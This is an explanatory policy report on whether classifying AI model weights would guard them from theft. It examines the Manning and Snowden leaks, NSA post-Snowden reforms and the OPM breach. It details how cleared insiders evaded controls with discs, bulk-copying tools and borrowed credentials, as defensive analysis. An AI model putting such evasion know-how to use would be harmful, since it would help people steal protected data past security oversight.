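# What leaks by cleared insiders show about protecting AI model weights through classification

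## Classified handling, cleared insiders and AI model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Classified information is information that a government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure would do. Model weights have mostly been outside this system so far, because private companies train most of the leading models and guard the weights as they see fit. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of the leading US laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to business judgement. One way to do this would be to classify the weights, or to make companies handle them as if they were classified.

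Some people would still need access to AI model weights if the weights were classified. Engineers load weights onto servers, administrators keep the servers running, and researchers alter the weights to improve the model. The US government has long had the same problem with its own secrets, and much of the record is public. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst, Edward Snowden and Reality Winner worked for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service), and Jack Teixeira served in the Air National Guard. All four held clearances when they took the material they became known for leaking, and none of them had to break in. Such people are usually called cleared insiders, meaning people with a clearance and authorised access who take or disclose protected information.

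### Why one copy is enough

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but needs hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though it may be possible to work this out from the weights themselves. These figures are for models from 2023, but the asymmetry does not depend on the exact amounts.

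An agency can change a stolen password or write a new war plan, but a developer cannot recall, patch or switch off stolen weights, because they run on someone else's machines. Better models will make the stolen one less impressive, but it will still be able to do everything it could on the day of the theft.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to researchers on application, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. In both cases, the weights seem to have leaked through people the developer had chosen to give them to. Neither company was using anything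 like classified controls, so the cases are good evidence that a leak is final but don't show whether such controls would have prevented it.

The defender's one advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This is a real difference from a printed report, which a person can carry out in a pocket. But a terabyte fits on a cheap portable drive, so size helps only where somebody limits or watches what leaves the system.

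### The executive order and its three levels

US classification rests almost entirely on presidential orders. The main exception, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out, is nuclear weapons information, which Congress put under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The order in force is Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still gave it as the guidance that agencies follow, and the Knight institute's article, from September 2026, linked to it as the governing text. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which only advises, listed structural change to the system among its main subjects in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

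The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the damage to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Confidential for "damage". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about which level applies must choose the lower one, and an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify at all must leave the information unclassified.

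To be classified, information must meet two conditions besides the risk of damage to national security. It must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources, or "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", where weights would most naturally fit. The government must also own it, control it, or have had it produced by or for itself. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers do not plainly meet this second condition, so an official could not simply classify them. A government contract or some form of government control might bring the weights within the order, or Congress could write a new law. Under an existing procedure, a contractor that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

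### Who gets in

Under the order, a person may have access to classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the particular information. People ordinarily call the finding of eligibility a security clearance.

A candidate for a security clearance needs a sponsor, since people cannot apply on their own. The candidate fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than a hundred pages on past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators then check the answers. For a Secret clearance, they work mostly from records, such as credit and police files. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and people who know the candidate. Finally, an adjudicator weighs the results against thirteen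 published guidelines, which include foreign influence, money trouble and past carelessness with protected information, and judges the person as a whole. An applicant with an old debt can still be approved, but hiding the debt might lead to a denial.

For decades, the government did not recheck most clearance holders until a reinvestigation came due, typically after five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. It has been replacing those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records.

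This process is reasonably good at finding lies, debts and undisclosed foreign ties, but much worse at predicting a change of mind. Someone who decides at 29 that the public ought to see a secret programme may have filled in an honest, unremarkable SF-86 at 23. The process also gives the government an intimate file on everyone it clears, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

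A clearance alone doesn't give someone access to classified information. Their work must also require it, a condition known as need-to-know. But somebody has to decide whether it does, and with a shared database that decision is often only about whether the person gets an account. The executive order on classification also favors sharing. Agency heads must make classified information "accessible to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions for access, and must, as far as practicable, use common computing standards that make it easier for those people to reach. Intelligence isn't worth much if it never reaches the analyst who needs it, but this is the wrong default for a single file that almost nobody should be able to access.

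A compartment further restricts who may see information that already has a classification level. Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, is intelligence material limited to people whom an agency has admitted to a named compartment, and TS/SCI is the Top Secret version. The order also allows special access programs, in which a small group of senior officials may impose stricter rules than the level would normally bring. They may do so when a statute requires it, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal criteria for access are not sufficient. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small", and officials must keep the number of such programs to an absolute minimum. If the government ever classified frontier weights, a compartment or special access program would suit them far better than an ordinary Top Secret marking.

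The levels have their own computer networks. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the Defense Department's network for material up to Secret. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries material up to TS/SCI. Both have email, search and web pages, much like an ordinary office network, but run over encrypted links separate from the public internet. They differ in who may log on and where the terminals may be. SIPRNet requires a Secret clearance, and hundreds of thousands of people in offices and military posts around the world have used it. JWICS requires a Top Secret clearance and admission to SCI, and its terminals belong in a SCIF, a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, which is a room or building accredited for TS/SCI.

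These controls keep outsiders out and keep people with only a Secret clearance away from Top Secret material, but they do very little to restrain a person who has properly logged on. The permissions inside each database determine how many files that person can open. Whether the files can leave depends on more mundane things, such as whether the computer has a working disk drive or printer and whether anybody reads the logs.

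### What "classified" can mean

People who propose to classify weights can mean a label, a set of controls, or criminal liability for disclosure. These have different sources and take different amounts of time to put in place, and a government can have any one without the others.

Officials could classify a set of weights in a day. An authorised official makes the decision and records the level, the reason and a date for declassification. Anyone who later copies or summarises the material carries the marking forward, which is called derivative classification and requires no such authority. In 2017, the last year with government-wide numbers, officials made 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight Institute. Under the order, a leak does not automatically declassify anything, so weights marked Top Secret would keep that classification even if someone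 stole them and posted them on the internet.

Controls are the guards, locked rooms, separate networks, clearances, logs and limits on copying. The order sets some general duties for controls, such as requiring information systems to prevent access by unauthorised persons, but the detailed requirements come from elsewhere and are revised separately. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the systems that handle classified information. According to *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026), the memorandum re-established a committee under the director of the NSA, sought to modernise it for the first time in more than three decades, and gave it the job of setting baseline cybersecurity requirements for all such systems. The government was therefore still reorganising how it sets the baseline for controls more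 than sixteen years after it issued the order that governs the labels.

A company whose model weights were suddenly classified would have few cleared staff, no accredited rooms big enough for a data centre, and a network that its customers reach over the internet. Either work on the model would stop until the company had fixed this, or somebody would grant an exception and the weights would be less protected than their marking requires. RAND thinks some of the measures needed to protect weights against the strongest attackers could take years to put in place. Weights can also be controlled without being classified, and there are proposals to do this by copying the rules for handling classified information.

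The government can also classify how it tests a model instead of the model itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, within a framework that is voluntary for developers (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The company would still hold the tested weights as a commercial asset.

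Criminal liability for leaking does not always depend on classification. Prosecutors usually charge leakers under the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the modern classification system and covers information "relating to the national defense". A classification marking helps to prove such a case but is not required. Some other statutes apply only to classified information, including one on communications intelligence and one on federal employees and contractors who remove classified documents without authority.

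Criminal law already covers the theft of model weights. Theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, with a maximum sentence of ten years, the same as for the Espionage Act offence that prosecutors most often bring against leakers. Classification might extend the law to someone who posts weights online for idealistic reasons, since ordinary trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone economically. Prosecution can deter later leaks, but it begins only after the weights have been copied and cannot undo that.

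### Grading the harm and grading the attacker

RAND's scale for AI weights has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker the system should thwart. These range from amateurs at SL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI is one of the many measures listed for SL5.

Classification grades the harm a leak would cause. A Top Secret marking indicates how bad that harm would be, but not whether the building holding the file could withstand a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or a bored administrator. RAND's security levels, such as SL3, describe roughly which attackers a system should keep out, but not whether its contents are worth that much protection. RAND acknowledges that the levels do not by themselves settle how much security a given model requires, so someone still has to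 judge the harm a leak would cause.

Under the executive order, an exceptional threat is one of the grounds for a special access program. For ordinary classified material, however, the level depends only on the damage that disclosure would cause, and many of the controls depend on the level. A government that classified weights as Top Secret would have judged how damaging their loss would be, but it would still have to work out which thieves its controls could stop.

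The two schemes also differ on who counts as a potential thief. Classification separates people with authorised access from everyone else, so a cleared administrator with a need to know counts as trusted. RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers, in the same class as well-known criminal hacking groups, and expects a system at SL3 to withstand them.

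## 2010 to 2013: Manning, Snowden and the first insider-threat rules

By that standard, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden were both trusted people. The Army gave Manning a clearance, taught her why the government classifies information and had her sign two nondisclosure agreements. In June 2008 she made a slide show on the subject, and it ended by advising against posting sensitive information on the internet. Nineteen months later she was uploading classified records to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

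The Army court-martialled Chelsea Manning as Bradley Manning, her name at the time. An Army appeals court upheld nearly all of the verdict in 2018. Its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States v. Manning*, describes in detail what she took and how.

### What a brigade analyst could open

Manning arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq in October 2009 as an intelligence analyst with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. Her job included downloading reports of military incidents, indexing them and plotting them on maps, so she routinely copied records in large numbers. The court described her as an excellent analyst for her rank and experience.

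Most of what Manning took came over SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. From her desk she could open incident reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a State Department database of diplomatic cables, Southern Command's assessments of Guantánamo detainees, and a Central Command investigation of an airstrike. As an analyst in Iraq she needed the Iraq reports, but it is much harder to see why she needed a cable from Reykjavik about a dispute among Britain, the Netherlands and Iceland. She looked for it because people at WikiLeaks were interested in it. The need-to-know rule also covered that cable, but nobody had to decide whether she met the rule before she could open it.

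Totals for Manning's leak depend on what one counts. Senator Susan Collins (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks*, cited about 260,000 State Department cables and 90,000 intelligence reports. Army investigators found that Manning had downloaded about 250,000 cables, but her guilty plea covered only just over 75 of them. The court recorded that she could not upload everything because one large file was corrupted. She also sent WikiLeaks 700 detainee assessments and a video of a helicopter attack.

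All of this was small compared with model weights. The incident reports from both wars fit on a compact disc, which holds about 700 megabytes, and the Guardian, one of the newspapers that published the cables, put their text at 1.6 gigabytes. A terabyte would fill more than 1,400 such discs. Nobody could carry a frontier model out of a building on discs, as Manning did with the cables.

WikiLeaks posted the Reykjavik cable shortly after Manning sent it, an Army counterintelligence report on 15 March 2010 and the helicopter video on 5 April. Anyone could see the leaks on the website, but the Army found their source only because Manning confided in a stranger online. On 20 May she began telling the hacker Adrian Lamo what she had done. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on 25 May, and the Army had confined her by about 30 May.

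The control on removable media failed. Manning worked in a SCIF, an accredited room with controlled entry, where she wrote classified files to discs that she then took to her quarters. She told Lamo that people carried discs of music and films in and out all the time, so one more drew no attention. To get her SIPRNet account, she had also promised not to put unauthorised programs on the network, but in March 2010 she installed Wget, a free tool that copies large numbers of files automatically. Her lawyers argued on appeal that only a technical barrier could count as a limit on access. The court held that a written policy was enough, so the policy helped to convict her, although it had not stopped the copying.

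Manning said the public ought to see the material. In a note to WikiLeaks, she wrote that the war reports would help in "removing the fog of war" and that she had already taken out anything that identified sources. When Lamo asked why she had not sold the files to Russia or China, she said the information belonged in the public domain. The government argued that she knew the danger. She had read and then leaked the Army report warning that material on WikiLeaks could help insurgents, terrorists and foreign forces plan attacks. The records she could open also contained tactics, unit locations and the names of people cooperating covertly with US forces.

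A military judge sentenced Manning to 35 years. On 17 January 2017 President Obama commuted this to time served plus 120 days, about seven years in all, but left the conviction in place. The American Civil Liberties Union had backed her appeal with a brief arguing that prosecutors could use the Espionage Act selectively against whistleblowers. According to The Intercept's *Chelsea Manning Appeals Unprecedented Conviction* (2016), the brief cited General David Petraeus, who gave eight notebooks of classified information to his biographer and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine. The appeals court was not persuaded and found no First Amendment right to make such disclosures, according to the summary in the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018).

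### Why so much was within reach

The wide access was deliberate. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that agencies' failure to share information had severely hampered their efforts to prevent them, and the government spent the following years opening its databases to more people. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told senators in March 2011 that the department had knowingly taken a risk because it wanted forces in the field to be able to "reach into any database" (Route Fifty, *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks*, 2011).

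Collins, the senior Republican on the committee hearing him, blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" for the loss. She also warned against a "knee-jerk retreat" from sharing, a concern shared by the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman. Jared Serbu, who covered the agencies' testimony for Federal News Radio, reported that the agencies were still exchanging sensitive data but now saw that they had to direct it to the people who needed it for their jobs.

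This reluctance to close the databases again shaped what followed. A government that wants a quarter of a million cables to be useful to analysts has to let many people read them, so it can only stop readers from copying in bulk and monitor what they do. The choice is different for model weights, because people can use a model without having a copy of it.

### Executive Order 13587 and the minimum standards

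President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011, after a seven-month review, according to SC Magazine's *White House order tackles insider threat post-WikiLeaks*. The order made the head of each agency with access to classified networks responsible for both sharing and protecting the information on them. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) required each agency to name a senior official to oversee this work, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance.

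The order also set up bodies to write and check the rules. A steering committee would oversee the effort, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence would jointly lead a National Insider Threat Task Force. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks* reported that the Defense Department and the NSA would together develop technical standards for protecting classified networks and assess whether agencies met them. The NSA had therefore been helping to set the government's standards for 20 months when it learned what Snowden had taken from its own networks.

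Removable media got immediate attention because Manning had used it to take the files out. The White House said in a fact sheet on the day of the order that agencies had already limited the number of users allowed to write to removable media and had strengthened accountability for violations. The reform was sensible but partial, because the users who kept the permission tended to be those whose jobs involved moving data.

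The order gave the task force a year to produce binding minimum standards, which came out about six weeks late, on 21 November 2012. The accompanying memorandum, the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), listed what every agency's programme had to include. Agencies had to be able to gather information about possible threats from across the organisation, analyse it in one place and respond to it. They had to monitor what employees did on classified networks, known as user activity monitoring. They also had to train staff to recognise insider threats, and to protect the privacy and civil liberties of the people they monitored.

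The standards required agencies to monitor their networks but did not themselves require a second person's approval for anything. Monitoring depends on somebody noticing an anomaly and acting on it before the insider has left. It may well catch a thief who takes weeks, but it is weaker against one who needs only an afternoon, which might be long enough to steal a set of model weights over a fast connection.

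Another gap was that the new standards did not require contractors to run their own insider-threat programmes. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that oversees companies with classified contracts, told them in *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry* that their version of the rules was still on its way. It became binding only in 2016. Snowden worked for contractors throughout his time at the NSA, so his employers had no such duty, although the NSA's own monitoring should have covered him because he worked in its buildings and used its networks.

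### How Snowden got and kept his access

Much of the official account of Snowden comes from a two-year review by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) announced that members had voted unanimously to adopt it in September 2016. At first the public saw only a three-page summary, as WGBH's *House Intel Panel* (2016) noted. The longer version, the committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), has large parts blacked out. To avoid disturbing a future trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or directly question his NSA colleagues and supervisors. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues and supervisors. The review is therefore more reliable on logs, dates and procedures than on Snowden's character.

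Snowden joined the CIA in 2006 as an entry-level computer technician. He had poor relations with his managers there, and in early 2009 he applied to an NSA contractor. The NSA checked his record in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March 2009, found nothing against him and approved him a week later. About three weeks after the check, the database carried an entry that the public version of the review blacks out. The NSA did not learn of it, but the CIA saw it in 2010, when his employer, Dell, tried to place him on CIA work, and refused him access to its information. The committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known about the entry.

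Snowden's periodic reinvestigation was another chance to spot the problem. A contractor for the government's personnel office finished it in May 2011 and found nothing derogatory. The investigators had not verified his CIA employment or spoken to his CIA supervisors, and they added no references to the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. The government's counterintelligence office judged the work incomplete only in August 2013, when he was already in Russia.

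From the spring of 2012 Snowden was a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii. As a privileged user, he could reach data that ordinary users could not, and his work included moving large numbers of files between servers. He began copying documents in bulk on 12 July 2012. One of his tools was Wget, the free program Manning had used two years earlier, but in this case it was on the network legitimately for administrators. He also used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal drives. The committee found that he had persuaded several co-workers to let him use their security credentials, and that one of them later lost a clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied tricking his colleagues.

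The documents came from the NSA's internal network and JWICS, the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, for an analyst's job that gave him access to more documents. His new desk lacked the kind of computer he had been using to take files out, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours and used the one there. He had no work reason to go back, but apparently nobody had ended his access when he changed jobs.

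Snowden's leak was discovered as late as Manning's. He flew to Hong Kong on 19 May 2013, after telling his supervisor that he needed medical leave. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, after the leave ended, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first story from the documents the same day.

### Which of the new rules had reached Hawaii

The executive order was nine months old when Snowden began copying, and the minimum standards came out four months after that. Neither was fully in force at the NSA. The House committee later directed the intelligence agencies to finish applying the standards to their Top Secret networks by 1 October 2014, more than a year after he had left. The committee published no list of which measures were working in Hawaii, but its account of his time there gives a rough indication.

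The NSA logged user activity on ordinary desktop computers and had alerts for abnormal traffic. Snowden's copying did not set off the alerts because moving large amounts of data was his job. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was unusually full and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. In August 2012 he asked for a type of computer that was common at the site and needed no special approval. The committee concluded that the computer's set-up left a loophole he could exploit.

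Other controls were missing. The committee thought three simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting bulk-copying tools, disabling removable media for staff who didn't need it, and requiring two people for any transfer to removable media. The first two may have been less effective than the committee thought, at least against an administrator. The copying tool had legitimate uses on that network, so honest work would also have set off alarms, and someone whose job involves moving files can probably get permission to use a removable drive. The two-person rule looks much stronger, since he would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague for every transfer.

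The supervision of privileged users therefore failed in Snowden's case. Chris Inglis, then the NSA's deputy director, has described how siloed systems, password sharing and missed signals let Snowden work undetected, according to the notes to the Hybrid Identity Protection Podcast's *Inside the Snowden Breach with Chris Inglis* (2025). An AI company would face much the same difficulty, because its engineers routinely copy weights between servers, and a theft could look like an ordinary transfer to an unusual destination.

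### How many documents

The committee put the number of documents that Snowden removed at more than 1.5 million, excluding 374,000 blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system. The figure is based on the NSA's own reconstruction, which no outsider has checked.

Journalists' numbers are far lower. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of the Guardian, told a British parliamentary committee in December 2013 that the paper had about 58,000 of Snowden's files. The House committee found that by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the total, which would be fewer than 1,500 documents. These figures don't strictly conflict, because they count different things: the documents Snowden removed, those one newspaper held and those the press used. The dispute is about what happened to the rest. Snowden says he never gave the full set to anyone. The committee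 did not accept this, and cited a Russian parliamentarian who said in June 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence with the Russian government.

Because of this uncertainty, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents, assuming an adversary might have any of them. The committee criticised the intelligence agencies for assessing only a small part. Nobody could tell from the logs what a foreign service had seen. If model weights were stolen, their owner might be just as unsure who had them.

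### Conscience or grievance

Snowden has said that he acted to inform the public about surveillance he considered a threat to privacy. He said his "breaking point" was the March 2013 testimony in which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied to Congress that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. Some of the programmes he exposed collect communications under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers gathering intelligence from foreigners abroad.

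The committee rejected nearly all of this. It described Snowden as a disgruntled employee who began copying files two weeks after a reprimand over an angry email, eight months before Clapper testified. It found that most of the documents concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes with no bearing on individual privacy. A Pentagon review identified 13 high-risk issues. Eight concerned US military capabilities, and the committee believed troops would be at greater risk if Russia or China had that information. The committee also found no sign that Snowden had raised legal or moral objections with any official, though he says he spoke to more than ten.

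The dates count against the Clapper story, but they do not prove that Snowden acted out of pique. A co-worker from an earlier posting remembered him saying, well before the quarrel in Hawaii, that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another remembered him having no doubts about the legality of the NSA's work. The committee argued that a Pentagon regulation protected him from reprisals if he complained, but it conceded that the main whistleblower law for the intelligence agencies did not explicitly forbid reprisals. Barton Gellman, who reported on the documents for the Washington Post, accused the committee of getting basic facts about Snowden's life wrong, including whether he had a high-school equivalency diploma. The committee noted in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen the official record of the diploma.

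The disclosures also had effects that many people welcomed. ASIS International's *The State of Insider Threat Initiatives 10 Years After Snowden* credits them with forcing US leaders to be more open about surveillance and with starting a major reform of it. Whether people with Snowden's or Manning's motives would want to take model weights is a separate question, but motives matter less to the design of controls than one might expect. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer would have hindered Snowden whether he acted from conscience or resentment.

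### Forty fixes and the people who checked them

Within weeks of the first stories, the NSA drew up a list of repairs called Secure-the-Net. Richard Ledgett, a senior NSA official, told Reuters in an interview carried by VOA that there were 41 technical measures, including tagging and tracking data, more frequent screening of people with administrator access, and "two-person control of every place where someone could access data". The number changed over time and was 40 by June 2015.

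The agency's new director, Michael Rogers, also appointed Anne Neuberger as its first chief risk officer. *How the NSA's First CRO is Integrating Risk Management Into National Security* (Tuttle, 2015) traced the post to the shock of the leaks. Neuberger said that the agency had reached a point where "a single individual can cause catastrophic harm" (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Post-Snowden, NSA Crafts New Plan to Protect National Secrets*). Ten years later she described the reforms in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article on whether a government AI project could keep its weights safe. Under the reforms, two authorised people had to sign off on decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, a rule similar to the multi-party approval that RAND would recommend for access to weights. Staff also watched for unusual behaviour by insiders, and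 independent auditors looked for breaches of security protocol.

Neuberger was describing how the system was meant to work. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reported how far it had got by the summer of 2016. The report was classified until 2017, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) described the released version as heavily redacted. The auditors visited four NSA sites and examined seven of the 40 measures, all concerning privileged access, because they thought these mattered most for stopping insiders.

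| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Done, December 2014 |
| Count the administrators and remove access that was not needed | Done, August 2013 |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication (a second proof of identity at log-in) for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk administrators left out |
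| Technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effective; did not cover all privileged users |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective; numbers rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents (staff allowed to use removable media to move data) | Not effective; numbers rose |

The two measures meant to cut the numbers of privileged users and data transfer agents did not produce a verifiable reduction in either. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. In the summer of 2013 they removed privileged access from one group of users, made them reapply with a justification, and recorded the measure as complete in July. The auditors found that this exercise had only established how many privileged users there were, and that the number then rose steadily. The list of data transfer agents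 had become corrupted in the months before the breach. Early in 2014 the NSA told everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to apply, received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the old total, and counted the difference as a reduction. The number rose over the next twelve months.

The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that it had marked some as complete when they were only partly done, sometimes writing the supporting report afterwards. They blamed the lack of a strategy. NSA officials had started on the measures before assessing the risks to their networks, which they did not do until April 2016. The agency replied that it had been responding to an emergency and that nobody could remove insider risk altogether. It called its progress "a good news story" and said it had to balance security against a mission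 that changed daily. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the risk could not be eliminated but refused to soften the findings.

The House committee also found that many of the measures were unfinished in July 2014, a year after the leak, including two-stage controls for administrators, which it considered simple. Four remained unfinished in August 2016. That month, the CIA, which had not suffered this loss, still did not require a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, on its main systems. Congress had told the NSA to plan to complete its security improvements by the end of 2018.

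In a public report in July 2018, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access in its data centres and equipment rooms. These delays happened even though the agency had a large budget, deep technical skill and a major embarrassment to recover from. An AI company ordered to classify its weights could just as easily report a control as finished because someone had written the policy.

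## 2015: The theft of clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management

In 2014 and 2015 hackers copied records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. The hackers were outsiders who broke into unclassified systems, but the theft bears on the use of clearances to protect model weights because OPM ran background investigations for most of the government. Its files showed who had applied for a clearance and what investigators had learned about their debts, illnesses and relatives.

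### A stolen log-in

The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. Krebs on Security (2016) summarised its timeline. OPM learned of an intruder on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told it that data was leaving its network. Intruders had been active there since at least November 2013. They had taken manuals for OPM's computer systems, and officials later likened these manuals to a blueprint, according to Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015).

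OPM decided to watch the intruder, whom the committee called Hacker X1, to gather intelligence. On 7 May, while OPM was watching X1, someone else logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM. This second intruder, Hacker X2, installed malware and a back door. Later that month X1 put software that records keystrokes on the workstations of several database administrators. On 27 May OPM removed X1 from its network in an operation it named "the Big Bang", and was confident that this had solved the problem.

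X2 was still in OPM's network. X2 took the background-investigation files in July and August 2014 and the personnel records of 4.2 million federal employees in December, then began taking the fingerprints on 26 March 2015. OPM found the first sign of X2 on 15 April 2015, more than eleven months after the KeyPoint log-in.

The theft was more like Snowden's than it first appears. Snowden had used colleagues' credentials and X2 used a contractor's, so both appeared to be authorised users. The committee thought that two-factor log-in (a second proof of identity) for remote users would have shut X2 out. It would probably have stopped someone who had only a stolen password. But OPM adopted it in early 2015, and X2 apparently still took the fingerprints that March, perhaps because a back door doesn't require a password.

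OPM's count of the losses grew as it investigated. In June 2015 it announced the theft of the 4.2 million personnel records. In July, OPM (2015) added background-investigation records on 21.5 million people: 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly applicants' spouses or live-in partners. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Update on Recent Cyber Incidents at OPM* (2015), 3.6 million people were in both sets, so the total was 22.1 million. In September OPM raised the number of people whose fingerprints the hackers had taken from 1.1 million to 5.6 million, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed.

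Even these numbers may be incomplete. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that the committee's staff had traced the intruders back to 2012 and found that OPM's logs were too poor for the country ever to know for certain which documents it had lost.

### Seven years of warnings

OPM's inspector general had been warning about its computer security since the 2007 fiscal year. Esser (2015), the official in charge of the audits, testified to the House committee in *OPM: Data Breach* that each office had looked after its own systems. The staff responsible for security often had no background in it and did the work on top of another full-time job.

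In 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal security assessment that every federal system must have. Two of them belonged to the office that handled background investigations. A system without an authorisation may have been secure, but nobody had finished checking. The inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM kept them all running.

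Another gap was in the use of smart cards, which federal systems were supposed to require at log-in from the start of the 2012 fiscal year. By late 2014, more than 95 per cent of OPM's workstations required a card to get onto the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. An official could therefore have described the control as nearly complete or entirely missing, depending on whether they counted workstations or applications. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) also found that the agency had no full inventory of its servers and databases.

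That audit came out on 12 November 2014, about three months after the clearance files were stolen. It might have helped protect the personnel records and fingerprints, but only the earlier warnings could have saved the clearance files. Money was part of the problem. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, the least of the 24 agencies the committee listed, though it was responsible for more than two million background checks a year. The committee nevertheless blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology".

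### What the files offer a foreign service

OPM's files held each applicant's SF-86, the clearance questionnaire, and often what investigators had heard in interviews. A foreign intelligence service that wants a source has to find someone with access and a reason for that person to cooperate, and the files help with both. The service can offer money to someone in debt, approach someone through a friend listed as a foreign contact, or pressure relatives who live within its reach.

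Extortion is the most obvious use of the files, though perhaps not the best. Applicants who admitted to drug use or psychiatric treatment on the form can't be blackmailed with a threat to tell the government, because it already knows. A threat to tell a spouse or the neighbours may still work. Schneier on Security's *Hackers Steal Personal Information of US Security-Clearance Holders* (2014) called the database a nice one to have for anyone choosing targets for blackmail or bribery. It was published on 17 July in response to early reports of an intrusion, the same summer that X2 was copying the files.

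The files could also expose intelligence officers, including some who weren't in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an officer posing as a diplomat might have no record at OPM. A foreign service could compare an embassy's staff with the stolen files and look for people who should have had a record but didn't. The stolen fingerprints are a longer-lasting risk because they can't be replaced, and an officer travelling under a false name might have to give them at a border. OPM said in 2015 that the potential to misuse fingerprints was limited but might grow as technology advanced.

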